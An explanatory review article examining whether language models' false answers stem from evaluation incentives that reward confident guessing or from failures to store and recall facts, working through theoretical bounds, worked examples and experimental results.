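# Whether language models' false answers come from rewards for confident guessing or from memory errors

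## What a false answer is, and the two explanations of it

A language model is a program that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. They sometimes answer factual questions with plausible false statements presented as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Researchers disagree about why models produce these statements when they could admit ignorance. One explanation is that training and testing reward confident guessing. Another is that there are errors in what the model has stored or in how it retrieves it.

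Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of their first author, the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

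The prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know", but it gave a date each time. A model that had stored one wrong date would probably have repeated it, so three different dates look more like samples from a range of possible dates, though three attempts are few. DeepSeek-V3 was not unusual. The same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three titles with three different years, all wrong. In November 2025 the team tested newer systems for a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). When asked what PGGB stands for, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a specific but wrong expansion, such as DeepSeek's "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

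### Terms

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own paper had done so. Readers get a warning to check the date from "I'm not sure, perhaps 15 June" but not from "15 June" alone. If a study counts both answers as the same error, its results also can't show whether a model only lacked a fact or lacked it and answered without signalling any doubt.

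An abstention is a response that declines to answer or says the answer is not known. It is not a hallucination, although many tests score it the same as a wrong answer.

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example dialogues, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those that score well. Nobody marks answers right or wrong during pretraining. That happens later, in post-training and in the tests developers use to compare and select models. Grading therefore cannot have caused a hallucination that is already present in a base model.

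Calibration is agreement between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. On days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A calibrated model can still make false statements. If it gives each day of the year a probability of 1 in 365 of being a stranger's birthday, it is perfectly calibrated, but it will nearly always be wrong if it has to name one. To avoid the error, it would need a rule for declining to answer when its probabilities are low.

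### The two explanations

According to the reward explanation, models give false answers because training or evaluation rewards a guess more than "I don't know". Its main proponents are Kalai and his co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They compare the model to a student in an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student loses nothing by guessing. In the birthday case, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an "incentive problem" and models as always being in "exam mode".

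Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce errors even from a corpus with no falsehoods, because some facts follow no pattern and the corpus does not contain them all. They use rewards only to explain why the errors survive post-training, which ought to remove them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". This version of the reward explanation is therefore consistent with base models hallucinating. Evidence that assistants guess just as often when guessing is no longer rewarded would count against it.

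John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a related idea earlier, in a talk that The Decoder reported on. He sorted hallucinations roughly into two types. One was "pattern completion behavior", in which the model fails to express its own uncertainty. This explanation also places the fault in how the model answers, and it assumes that the model is uncertain.

According to the memory explanation, models give false answers because they did not store the fact or could not recall it. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave an early popular version of this view in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), where he likened a language model to a compressed image file that keeps the general look of a picture but discards the detail. When someone asks for a discarded detail, the program fills the gap using the surrounding information, and the result looks as sharp as the rest.

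Researchers who attribute false answers to memory errors disagree about where memory fails. Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that a model has limited room for facts that follow no pattern, and that even the best use of that room leaves some falsehoods looking like facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but cannot retrieve (lost keys). They conclude that leading models have stored nearly all the facts in their test, and they put most of the blame on retrieval. In one of their examples, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates errors about things absent from a model's training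 data from errors about facts that were in the data but that the model reproduces imperfectly. It presents its mathematics as a limit on memorizing unstructured facts and does not claim to be a complete theory of hallucination.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) lists evaluation incentives and compression as complementary frameworks. The incentive explanation from Kalai's group assumes that models have gaps in their knowledge, because a model only has to guess when it doesn't know the answer. The memory theorists have to explain why a model that doesn't know a date gives one anyway instead of admitting it doesn't know. Guo and Li raise this difficulty themselves. If capacity is short, one would expect the model to forget, and compression alone doesn't explain why its errors are confident claims.

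### Guesses, bluffs and sincere errors

Two extreme explanations help to sort the evidence. In the first, which might be called random corruption, the stored fact has been damaged and the model outputs the damaged version. Chiang's essay gives a nearly pure example, though it involves a photocopier rather than a language model. In 2013 a German construction company noticed that its Xerox copier changed the room sizes on a floor plan. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. Because the labels looked similar, the copier had saved space by storing one of them and printing it three times. The damage was systematic, so it was "random" only in the sense that it was unrelated to any reward. No grader had rewarded the copier for filling in a number, it had no option of leaving the label blank, and nothing inside it marked the second and third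 labels as doubtful. If all hallucinations were like this, changing the reward for "I don't know" would not affect them.

The opposite explanation is that the model is bluffing. A guess is an answer the model has little basis for. A bluff is a guess stated confidently even though the model has some usable signal that it does not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues take both words from exams, where students guess on multiple-choice questions and bluff on written ones, for example by writing "September 30" when they could defend only "sometime in autumn". Calling a model's answer a bluff need not imply that the model intends to deceive. The signal might be a low probability on the chosen answer, disagreement between repeated answers, or something researchers can read from the network's internal activity. If hallucinations were mostly bluffs, they should become rarer once abstaining is rewarded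 more, because the model can use the signal to tell when to abstain.

A bluff and a corrupted record may produce identical output. An error is sincere if the model has no sign that its answer is wrong. The birthday case is almost certainly a guess. The three conflicting dates suggest that it was also a bluff, since a model with access to the spread of its own answers would have a reason for doubt. But we can't tell from the transcript alone whether DeepSeek-V3 could use that spread while writing a single reply.

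### Two factors, worked through

False answers usually occur when a fact is not available to the model and the model answers anyway. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and recalls the answers to 60. It guesses on a fraction g of the other 40 and abstains on the rest, and 10% of its guesses are right. The score counts only right answers.

| Questions recalled | Guessing frequency g | Right (score) | False | Abstained |
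|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| 80 | 1 | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 80.5 | 4.5 | 15 |

With g = 1, the model guesses 40 times, gets 4 right and gives 36 false answers. With g = 0.25, it guesses 10 times and gives 9 false answers, a drop of three quarters, and its score falls by 3 points. If recall rises to 80 instead and the model still always guesses, false answers fall by half and the score rises by 18 points. A developer who looks only at the score would try to improve memory and have a mild reason to avoid abstention.

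If k is the share of questions recalled, g the share of the remaining questions on which the model guesses, and p the chance that a guess is right, the share of false answers is (1 − k) × g × (1 − p). The memory explanation is about 1 − k, and the reward explanation is about g. Because the factors multiply, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a model's hallucinations is due to memory. Setting either k to 1 or g to 0 would remove them all. The benefit of better recall also depends on how often the model guesses. With p at 0.1, raising recall from 60 to 80 questions out of 100 removes 18 false answers from a model that always guesses and 4.5 from one that guesses a quarter of the time. It is possible, though, to say which factor accounts for a given difference between two models, two prompts or two stages of training.

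OpenAI published results for two models that come close to the example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the older model o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. If a guess is again right 10% of the time, these results work out to a recall of about 16% and a guessing frequency of 0.99 for o4-mini, and a recall of about 19% and a guessing frequency of 0.36 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Giving o4-mini the newer model's guessing frequency without changing its recall would lower its false answers from 75% to about 27%, close to the newer model's 26%, so nearly all of the difference comes from guessing frequency.

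This does not yet confirm the reward explanation, because the figures show that one model guesses less but not why. Its developers may have changed the rewards, or the model may have become better at recognizing when it doesn't know. An earlier comparison, in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, points to the second possibility. The smaller models gpt-4o-mini and o1-mini answered fewer questions correctly than the larger gpt-4o and o1-preview, which OpenAI attributed to their having less knowledge of the world. The two o1 models, built to spend more time reasoning before they answer, left more questions unattempted than the two gpt-4o models did. OpenAI suggested that they may use the reasoning to recognize when they don't know. Reasoning therefore seems to have led the models to leave more questions unattempted without any apparent change in scoring.

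The worked example also assumes that a recalled fact is always right, which leaves out sincere errors and is certainly false in some cases. Suppose that 5 of the 60 "recalled" answers are wrong and that the model holds them in exactly the same way as the other 55. The model then gives 41 false answers at g = 1, 14 at g = 0.25, and 5 even if it never guesses. A reward for abstaining could prevent those 5 only by also making the model abstain on things it has right. Such errors might come from a misconception repeated in the training text, but Guo and Li argue that they can also arise from perfect data. In their idealized setting, a model with limited memory rates statements for truth. It does best on the usual training measure if it gives high confidence to every fact and gives each non-fact either no confidence or exactly as much as a fact. The model then can't distinguish the non-facts in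 that second group from facts.

Kim and colleagues give a rough first estimate of how large this group is in practice. They took questions that two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly, and asked them again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that 36% fell to 4%, while the share of questions on which the model never got the answer but admitted doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%. The models could therefore be brought to admit doubt about most of their persistent errors, and the remaining 4% are better candidates for sincere error. Because the study covered only questions the models had got wrong,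 it did not measure how often the same instruction would make them decline questions they could answer.

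## How next-word training produces plausible falsehoods without any reward

Kalai and colleagues offer a proof that pretraining produces errors even when the corpus contains no falsehoods. They derive a lower limit on how often a model must state falsehoods, without assuming a grader or points for guessing. The proof compares producing true statements with telling true statements from false ones, and shows that a model that is bad at telling them apart must also produce false ones.

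The proof needs a condition on the model because some models never state a falsehood. For example, a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that copies random sentences from an error-free corpus. But both predict text poorly, and the theorem includes a term that measures one aspect of their poor fit to the training text.

### From producing statements to classifying them

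Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts (V) and errors (E). "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume the training text contains no errors. A language model gives each text a probability. Its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors, which is the chance that a text sampled from the model is false.

They then set up a quiz on whether a text is valid. Half the items come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this quiz without further training. The classifier answers "valid" if the model gives the text a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. A model that produced only errors, all equally often, would give each one a probability of 1/E.

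The classifier can accept a false text or reject a true one. Each false text makes up 1/(2E) of the quiz, since the false texts share half of it equally. The classifier accepts a false text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each false text it accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Now suppose the classifier rejects some true texts, and that these make up a share b of the training distribution. They are b/2 of the quiz, so doubling their contribution to the misclassification rate gives b. If the model is calibrated, it also puts about b of its own probability on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can absorb very little of that, because each of them gets at most 1/E and there are only V of them. The remainder has to fall on errors. Adding the two cases together gives

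error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the threshold.

A small example shows how close this lower bound can be to the actual rate of falsehoods. Suppose the training distribution consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally common, and the model has seen the birthdays of 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each of the 800 statements it has seen a probability of 1 in 1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people, so each gets 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000. The classifier therefore rejects 200 true statements and makes no other mistakes. Those statements are 10% of the quiz, so twice the classifier's error rate is 20%. Subtracting V/E, which is about 0.3%, and δ, which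 is zero, shows that the model must produce falsehoods at least 19.7% of the time. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates, names and titles. For question answering, Kalai and colleagues replace V/E with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays this is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are wrong.

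The calibration term δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution those texts make up. One can estimate it by sampling texts from both the corpus and the model and comparing how many exceed the threshold. A small δ is a modest requirement, since even a model that had learned nothing about language and assigned every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

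Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why next-word training should keep δ small. The usual training loss is the average of −log p̂, where p̂ is the probability the model gives to a text from the corpus. One could adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. So if δ is not zero, a slight change to s in one direction lowers the loss. If the network is flexible enough to allow this crude adjustment, training should already have made it by the time it settles.

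### The singleton bound

The general limit is useful only if one knows how often the classifier would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues work this out for facts without a pattern. They assume each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independent of the answers to all other questions. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing everyone else's birthday doesn't help in guessing a stranger's.

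The proof in the supplement to the *Nature* paper treats answers that never appeared in the training text as if they were drawn after training, since the trained model cannot depend on them. Whichever dates the classifier accepts for an unseen person, its misclassification rate is one half. If it accepts more dates, it is more likely to accept the true one but also accepts more false ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. Multiplying one half by the factor of 2 gives one, so the model's error rate is at least the share of answers in the training distribution that concern unseen facts, less the corrections.

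Nobody can count the facts missing from a corpus, but a standard method estimates how often they would come up. It goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If a naturalist records 100 animals and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is 20%. The reasoning is that if each record is removed in turn and compared with the other 99, exactly 20 of the 100 turn out to be of a species the others don't include.

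Kalai and colleagues apply this to training examples. The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The constants are the same in the preprint and the *Nature* version, although the theorem number differs. The choice of 99% gives 6 ln 300, or about 34.2, which is rounded up to 35.

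For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 0.20 and N = 100 million, the correction for wrong answers is 0.005 and the correction for sample size is 0.015, so the bound is about 0.18 minus δ. With N = 10,000, the sample-size correction alone is about 0.90, which makes the bound negative. The theorem then guarantees no minimum error rate, but the model could still give false answers. At a singleton rate of 0.20, the bound rises above zero only with roughly 330,000 examples or more, even with perfect calibration.

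The supplement also describes a model whose error rate is close to the bound. It memorizes every answer it has seen, even once, and picks uniformly at random among the possible answers when it hasn't seen the answer to a question. This model is perfectly calibrated, and in the birthday case with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 0.201. So the theorem can't be improved much without further assumptions.

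The bound uses singletons only to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. It does not imply that models get singletons wrong, and the memorizing model gets every one right. Whether real networks retain a fact that appeared once in training is a separate question. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that leading models store many rare facts.

### Why the falsehoods look like facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the singleton bound and illustrated it with a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. When a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", the suggestion is useful because it matches what people write about lunch, whether or not Alexa Wilkins exists. But if a program uses the same probabilities to generate whole sentences,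 nearly all the lunches will be invented, and they will be as detailed as real ones.

Biographies and obituaries usually give a day and a month after the words "was born on", so a good predictor puts most of its probability on dates there. It learns to do this even for unfamiliar people, because the training text keeps introducing new people and usually gives their birthdays. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the date is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it instead puts 90% on "I don't know" and shares the remaining 10% among the dates, its loss rises to about 8.2. Next-word training therefore moves the model towards a spread of dates, and sampling from that spread produces one specific date.

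The bound holds however many admissions of ignorance the corpus contains, provided the text is error-free. In the memorizing model from the supplement, the probability of answering "I don't know" to a question matches how often that reply follows the question in the training distribution. Those replies reflect what the writers didn't know and don't indicate which birthdays are missing from the model.

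The loss in next-word training depends only on how much probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. It does not compare a wrong answer with an abstention, and changing how developers grade tests would not change it. This makes it hard to call next-word training a reward for guessing, though the abstract of the *Nature* paper does say that next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests "inadvertently reward unwarranted guessing". The spread over 365 dates is a sign of ignorance that later training could teach the model to use, but nothing in next-word training connects it to the words "I don't know".

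A confident, exact and plausible falsehood is not evidence for the reward explanation, because a base model that has never been graded would produce the same kind of sentence. Evidence for that explanation has to come from post-training, where Kalai and colleagues say grading has its effect.

### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption that training text contains no errors is false, but this doesn't weaken the argument. Kalai and colleagues expect real training text, which includes mistakes and conspiracy theories, to produce higher error rates.

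The assumption that facts have no pattern matters more. Kalai and Vempala assume that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. If many people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn their habits and may make fewer false statements about their lunches. Arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. Capitals of countries appear repeatedly in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound doesn't imply that a model will get them wrong.

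Titles of books and articles should have a low singleton rate, because authors advertise their work and a title usually appears on a personal page, in a CV, in an index and in other people's bibliographies. Yet invented references have been among the most prominent hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their theorem gives no statistical reason for them and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may represent such information badly, and they note that a network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text. This is close to the memory explanation. The singleton bound covers facts that are missing from the corpus, but it does not explain falsehoods about facts that appear there many times.

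Letter-counting errors come more clearly from the model itself, because the answer follows from a rule and doesn't depend on a missing fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it replied "2" or "3" in ten attempts. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D" and "EEP", which hide the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

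The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. That seems right for questions about obscure people, but there could be fewer errors if users mostly ask about famous ones. A singleton rate of 20% in a corpus does not mean a chatbot will be wrong 20% of the time.

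OpenAI's published curves for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated and became poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that these curves come from a multiple-choice test, whereas their theorem concerns the probabilities of whole statements. A fact can be worded in so many ways that measuring those probabilities may be intractable outside artificial settings. For large models, the claim that δ is small therefore rests mostly on the argument about the dial and on related kinds of calibration.

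### Abstention, and whether hallucination is inevitable

A model that declines to answer can make few errors without violating the bound, because the calibration term, δ, lowers the bound. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, check this for a model that always says "I don't know". The same check can be done for several models in the 1,000-person example, assuming the training distribution never contains "I don't know". The bound in the table is twice the misclassification rate, minus δ, minus the 0.3% for V/E.

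| Model | Twice the misclassification rate | δ | Bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls 800 birthdays, guesses the other 200 | 20% | 0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Recalls 800, says "I don't know" for the other 200 | 20% | 20% | below 0 | 0% |
| Only repeats the 800 birthdays it has seen | 20% | 20% | below 0 | 0% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | below 0 | 0% |
| Knows all 1,000 birthdays | 0% | 0% | below 0 | 0% |

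Most users would want the model that abstains on exactly the 200 people it knows nothing about. That model is miscalibrated by 20%, because in a fifth of cases it says "I don't know" where the training distribution has a date. It is a bad next-word predictor, since it gives no probability to statements that do occur. Developers who want such a model have to give up some predictive accuracy after pretraining.

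For this reason Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and that replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program proves that a model can avoid hallucinating entirely, though it can answer far fewer questions than a chatbot that can discuss anything. The same paper cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. The repeating model in the table does not produce that full range, as it never mentions the other 200 people.

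Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They define a world by a computable function that gives the single correct output for every input, and they say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from this function on at least one input. Their proof uses diagonalization, the method Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The rows of a table are all the models in some class, at every stage of training, and the columns are all possible questions. The 'correct' answers are then defined so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model in the list wrong on at least one question. A variation makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

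The argument is valid, but it has little to do with errors about birthdays. The proof takes the models as given, then defines the correct answers to contradict theirs. It does not estimate how often models err on questions people ask. Xu and colleagues' practical examples are problems too hard for the model to compute, such as listing every string of length n over a two-letter alphabet, which takes exponential time. Giving a stranger's birthday requires no computation once one has the record.

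Another difference is that Xu and colleagues' definition, read literally, counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. In their discussion, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. They also say that their theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge, such as a search engine or a database. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Xu and colleagues' proof that no model can be right about everything in every possible world doesn't settle how often a model could decline to respond when it lacks the answer.

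*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility result but denies, in its subtitle, that this result can explain practical problems with language models. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) defends inevitability on a different premise. The calibrated base model is the more useful case for choosing between the reward and memory explanations, because researchers can vary the singleton rate and the calibration and measure the effect.

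### Experiments on singletons and calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the effect of the singleton rate on models small enough to control. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were records from the film database IMDb, each with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They moved the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records repeated in samples of 10,000. As the rate increased, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

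The error rate rises with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but only half as steeply as expected for a calibrated model. At a singleton rate of 100%, an error rate of 50% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration is about 50% or more. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but they treated the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly. At their sample size, the *Nature* bound would be too weak to rule anything out, as in the example above, though Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, which leaves out questions and abstentions, loses only about 0.07 to sample size at N = 10,000.

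Bigram models also make errors because they choose each item based only on the one before it. After producing a genre, a bigram model can continue with the year of any other film in that genre, joining parts of two true records into a false one. Some of the falsehoods probably come from this limit rather than from facts missing from the data. Miao and Kearns report that models that look further back hallucinate less, but that the relationship between hallucination and the singleton rate stays the same.

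Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older neural language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer false biographies. In the more telling experiment, they kept the singleton rate fixed and disturbed the calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. In the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Errors in completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed near their earlier level, although errors kept falling slowly in a model trained without the repeated examples.

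Nobody rewarded these models for abstaining, and they did not learn to abstain. Miao and Kearns think the repetition made them overconfident about a few facts, so they produced those facts more often and made fewer uncertain statements. This makes a model more like the one in the table that only repeats what it has seen. They warn that the repetition could also make a model bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

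The effect was less consistent in GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of current chatbots. Late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10%. Repetition at both stages helped none of the four models. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely corroborating their account, and Kalai and Vempala were its named reviewers. The study supports the link between singletons and falsehoods in small models trained on artificial facts. Its evidence on calibration is weaker because the same intervention had opposite effects in two kinds of network.

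## Facts that are not stored, and facts that are stored but not recalled

When a model gives a wrong answer about a fact that appears in its training text, either it did not store the fact during training, or it stored the fact but did not recall it when asked. Both failures can produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires an experiment.

### How repeated exposure stores a fact

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed small models as they learned invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. Each time a person came up in training, the researchers wrote a new biography by picking a sentence pattern for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. They then tested the model on sentence patterns it had never seen used for that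 person. The model could not complete these by reciting a memorized sentence, so a correct prediction meant it had learned the fact independently of its wording.

The models learned in three phases. In a very short first phase, they learned which values are common, such as which cities turn up as birthplaces. By the end of it, their predictions were as good as possible without information about specific individuals. Their performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. In the third phase, they began to connect names with attributes. Zucchet and colleagues think the plateau occurs partly because a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can link a birthplace to that person.

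Retrieval depends on two kinds of component in the network. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and earlier research found that they behave like a lookup table, returning stored information when they receive the right key. For example, when the text reads "James Frida Zhu is a native of", an early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last word, "Zhu". The feed-forward layers use the combined name as a key and add stored information about Zhu. Because a birthplace should come next, a late attention layer picks it out and moves it to the final word, "of", where the model predicts the next word.

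The attention part of this circuit forms during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model from scratch and making it use attention patterns copied from an older one. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. They also conclude that the finished model does not retain the data it saw before the plateau ended. Seeing a fact before the network can look facts up therefore does little to help the model learn it.

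When some people appeared in the training data much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned facts about the rarer people slowly. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards gave the best results.

Zucchet and colleagues' model began making confident errors at the same time as it began learning facts about individuals. Before the plateau ended, its predictions for an unfamiliar person's birthplace matched the overall distribution of birthplaces. Afterwards, unlike the memorizing model in Kalai and colleagues' proof, it put too much probability on particular wrong birthplaces. A likely reason is that the training population was fixed. By the time the model had learned about individuals, it rarely encountered a new name, so the training loss did little to discourage overconfidence about unfamiliar people. The model was still less confident about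 them than about people it had learned, and later training could use that difference.

Further training can also damage facts that a model has already stored. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse, and mixing old biographies back in repaired only part of it. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network with no attention layers showed the same collapse, so the damage is probably in the stored associations rather than the lookup. Of the findings here, this one is closest to the random corruption in the copier example, but the model had only 44 million parameters outside its word embeddings, and a large chatbot may be less fragile.

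### Asking from the other direction

In these experiments, the model looks up attributes by name, because the biographies always put the name first. A question that gives the attribute and asks for the name offers no obvious key for the lookup. Berglund and colleagues documented the resulting failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2024). As Calderon and colleagues summarize it, models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?". Other researchers have attributed the failure to next-word training, the way learning proceeds, or training text that states most facts in only one order.

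A reversal error, such as failing to name Oasis as the band that first played at the Boardwalk, shows that a single wrong answer is poor evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact. Measuring how common such cases are requires asking about the same fact in several ways.

### The WikiProfile test

Calderon and colleagues built a test of this kind, called WikiProfile, from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. It contains 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test encoding, which is whether the model can reproduce the fact in a context like the one it learned from. In the first, the model gets the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and must continue it. In the second, it gets the same passage followed by a question about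 the bassist's name.

Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, once in words close to the article and once in everyday language. The other two name Paterson and ask which band he formed. The last four questions repeat these as multiple choice with four options.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, with and without thinking (text that a model generates before its final answer). They collected eight responses per question, about 4.5 million in total, and used another language model to grade them. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable responses were correct. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known only if the model passed all four recall questions. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not reason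 its way to a fact it had not stored.

The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
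| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall encoded facts amounting to 26% and 34% of the total, respectively. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower range of 25–33%.) Even with thinking, most of the facts these models didn't know had been encoded. The smallest Gemma model, by contrast, failed mostly because it had not stored the facts.

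Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma family, the share of facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall rose from 13% in the 1B model to about 32% in the 27B model. But the larger models had encoded far more facts that they could then fail to recall. Recall also improved with size, as the share of encoded facts that the models recalled without thinking rose from 6% to 47%.

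### Which facts are hard to recall

A fact's rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. For the strongest models on this test, most of the difficulty with rare facts is in retrieval, whereas earlier researchers usually took poor answers about obscure subjects as a sign of limited capacity.

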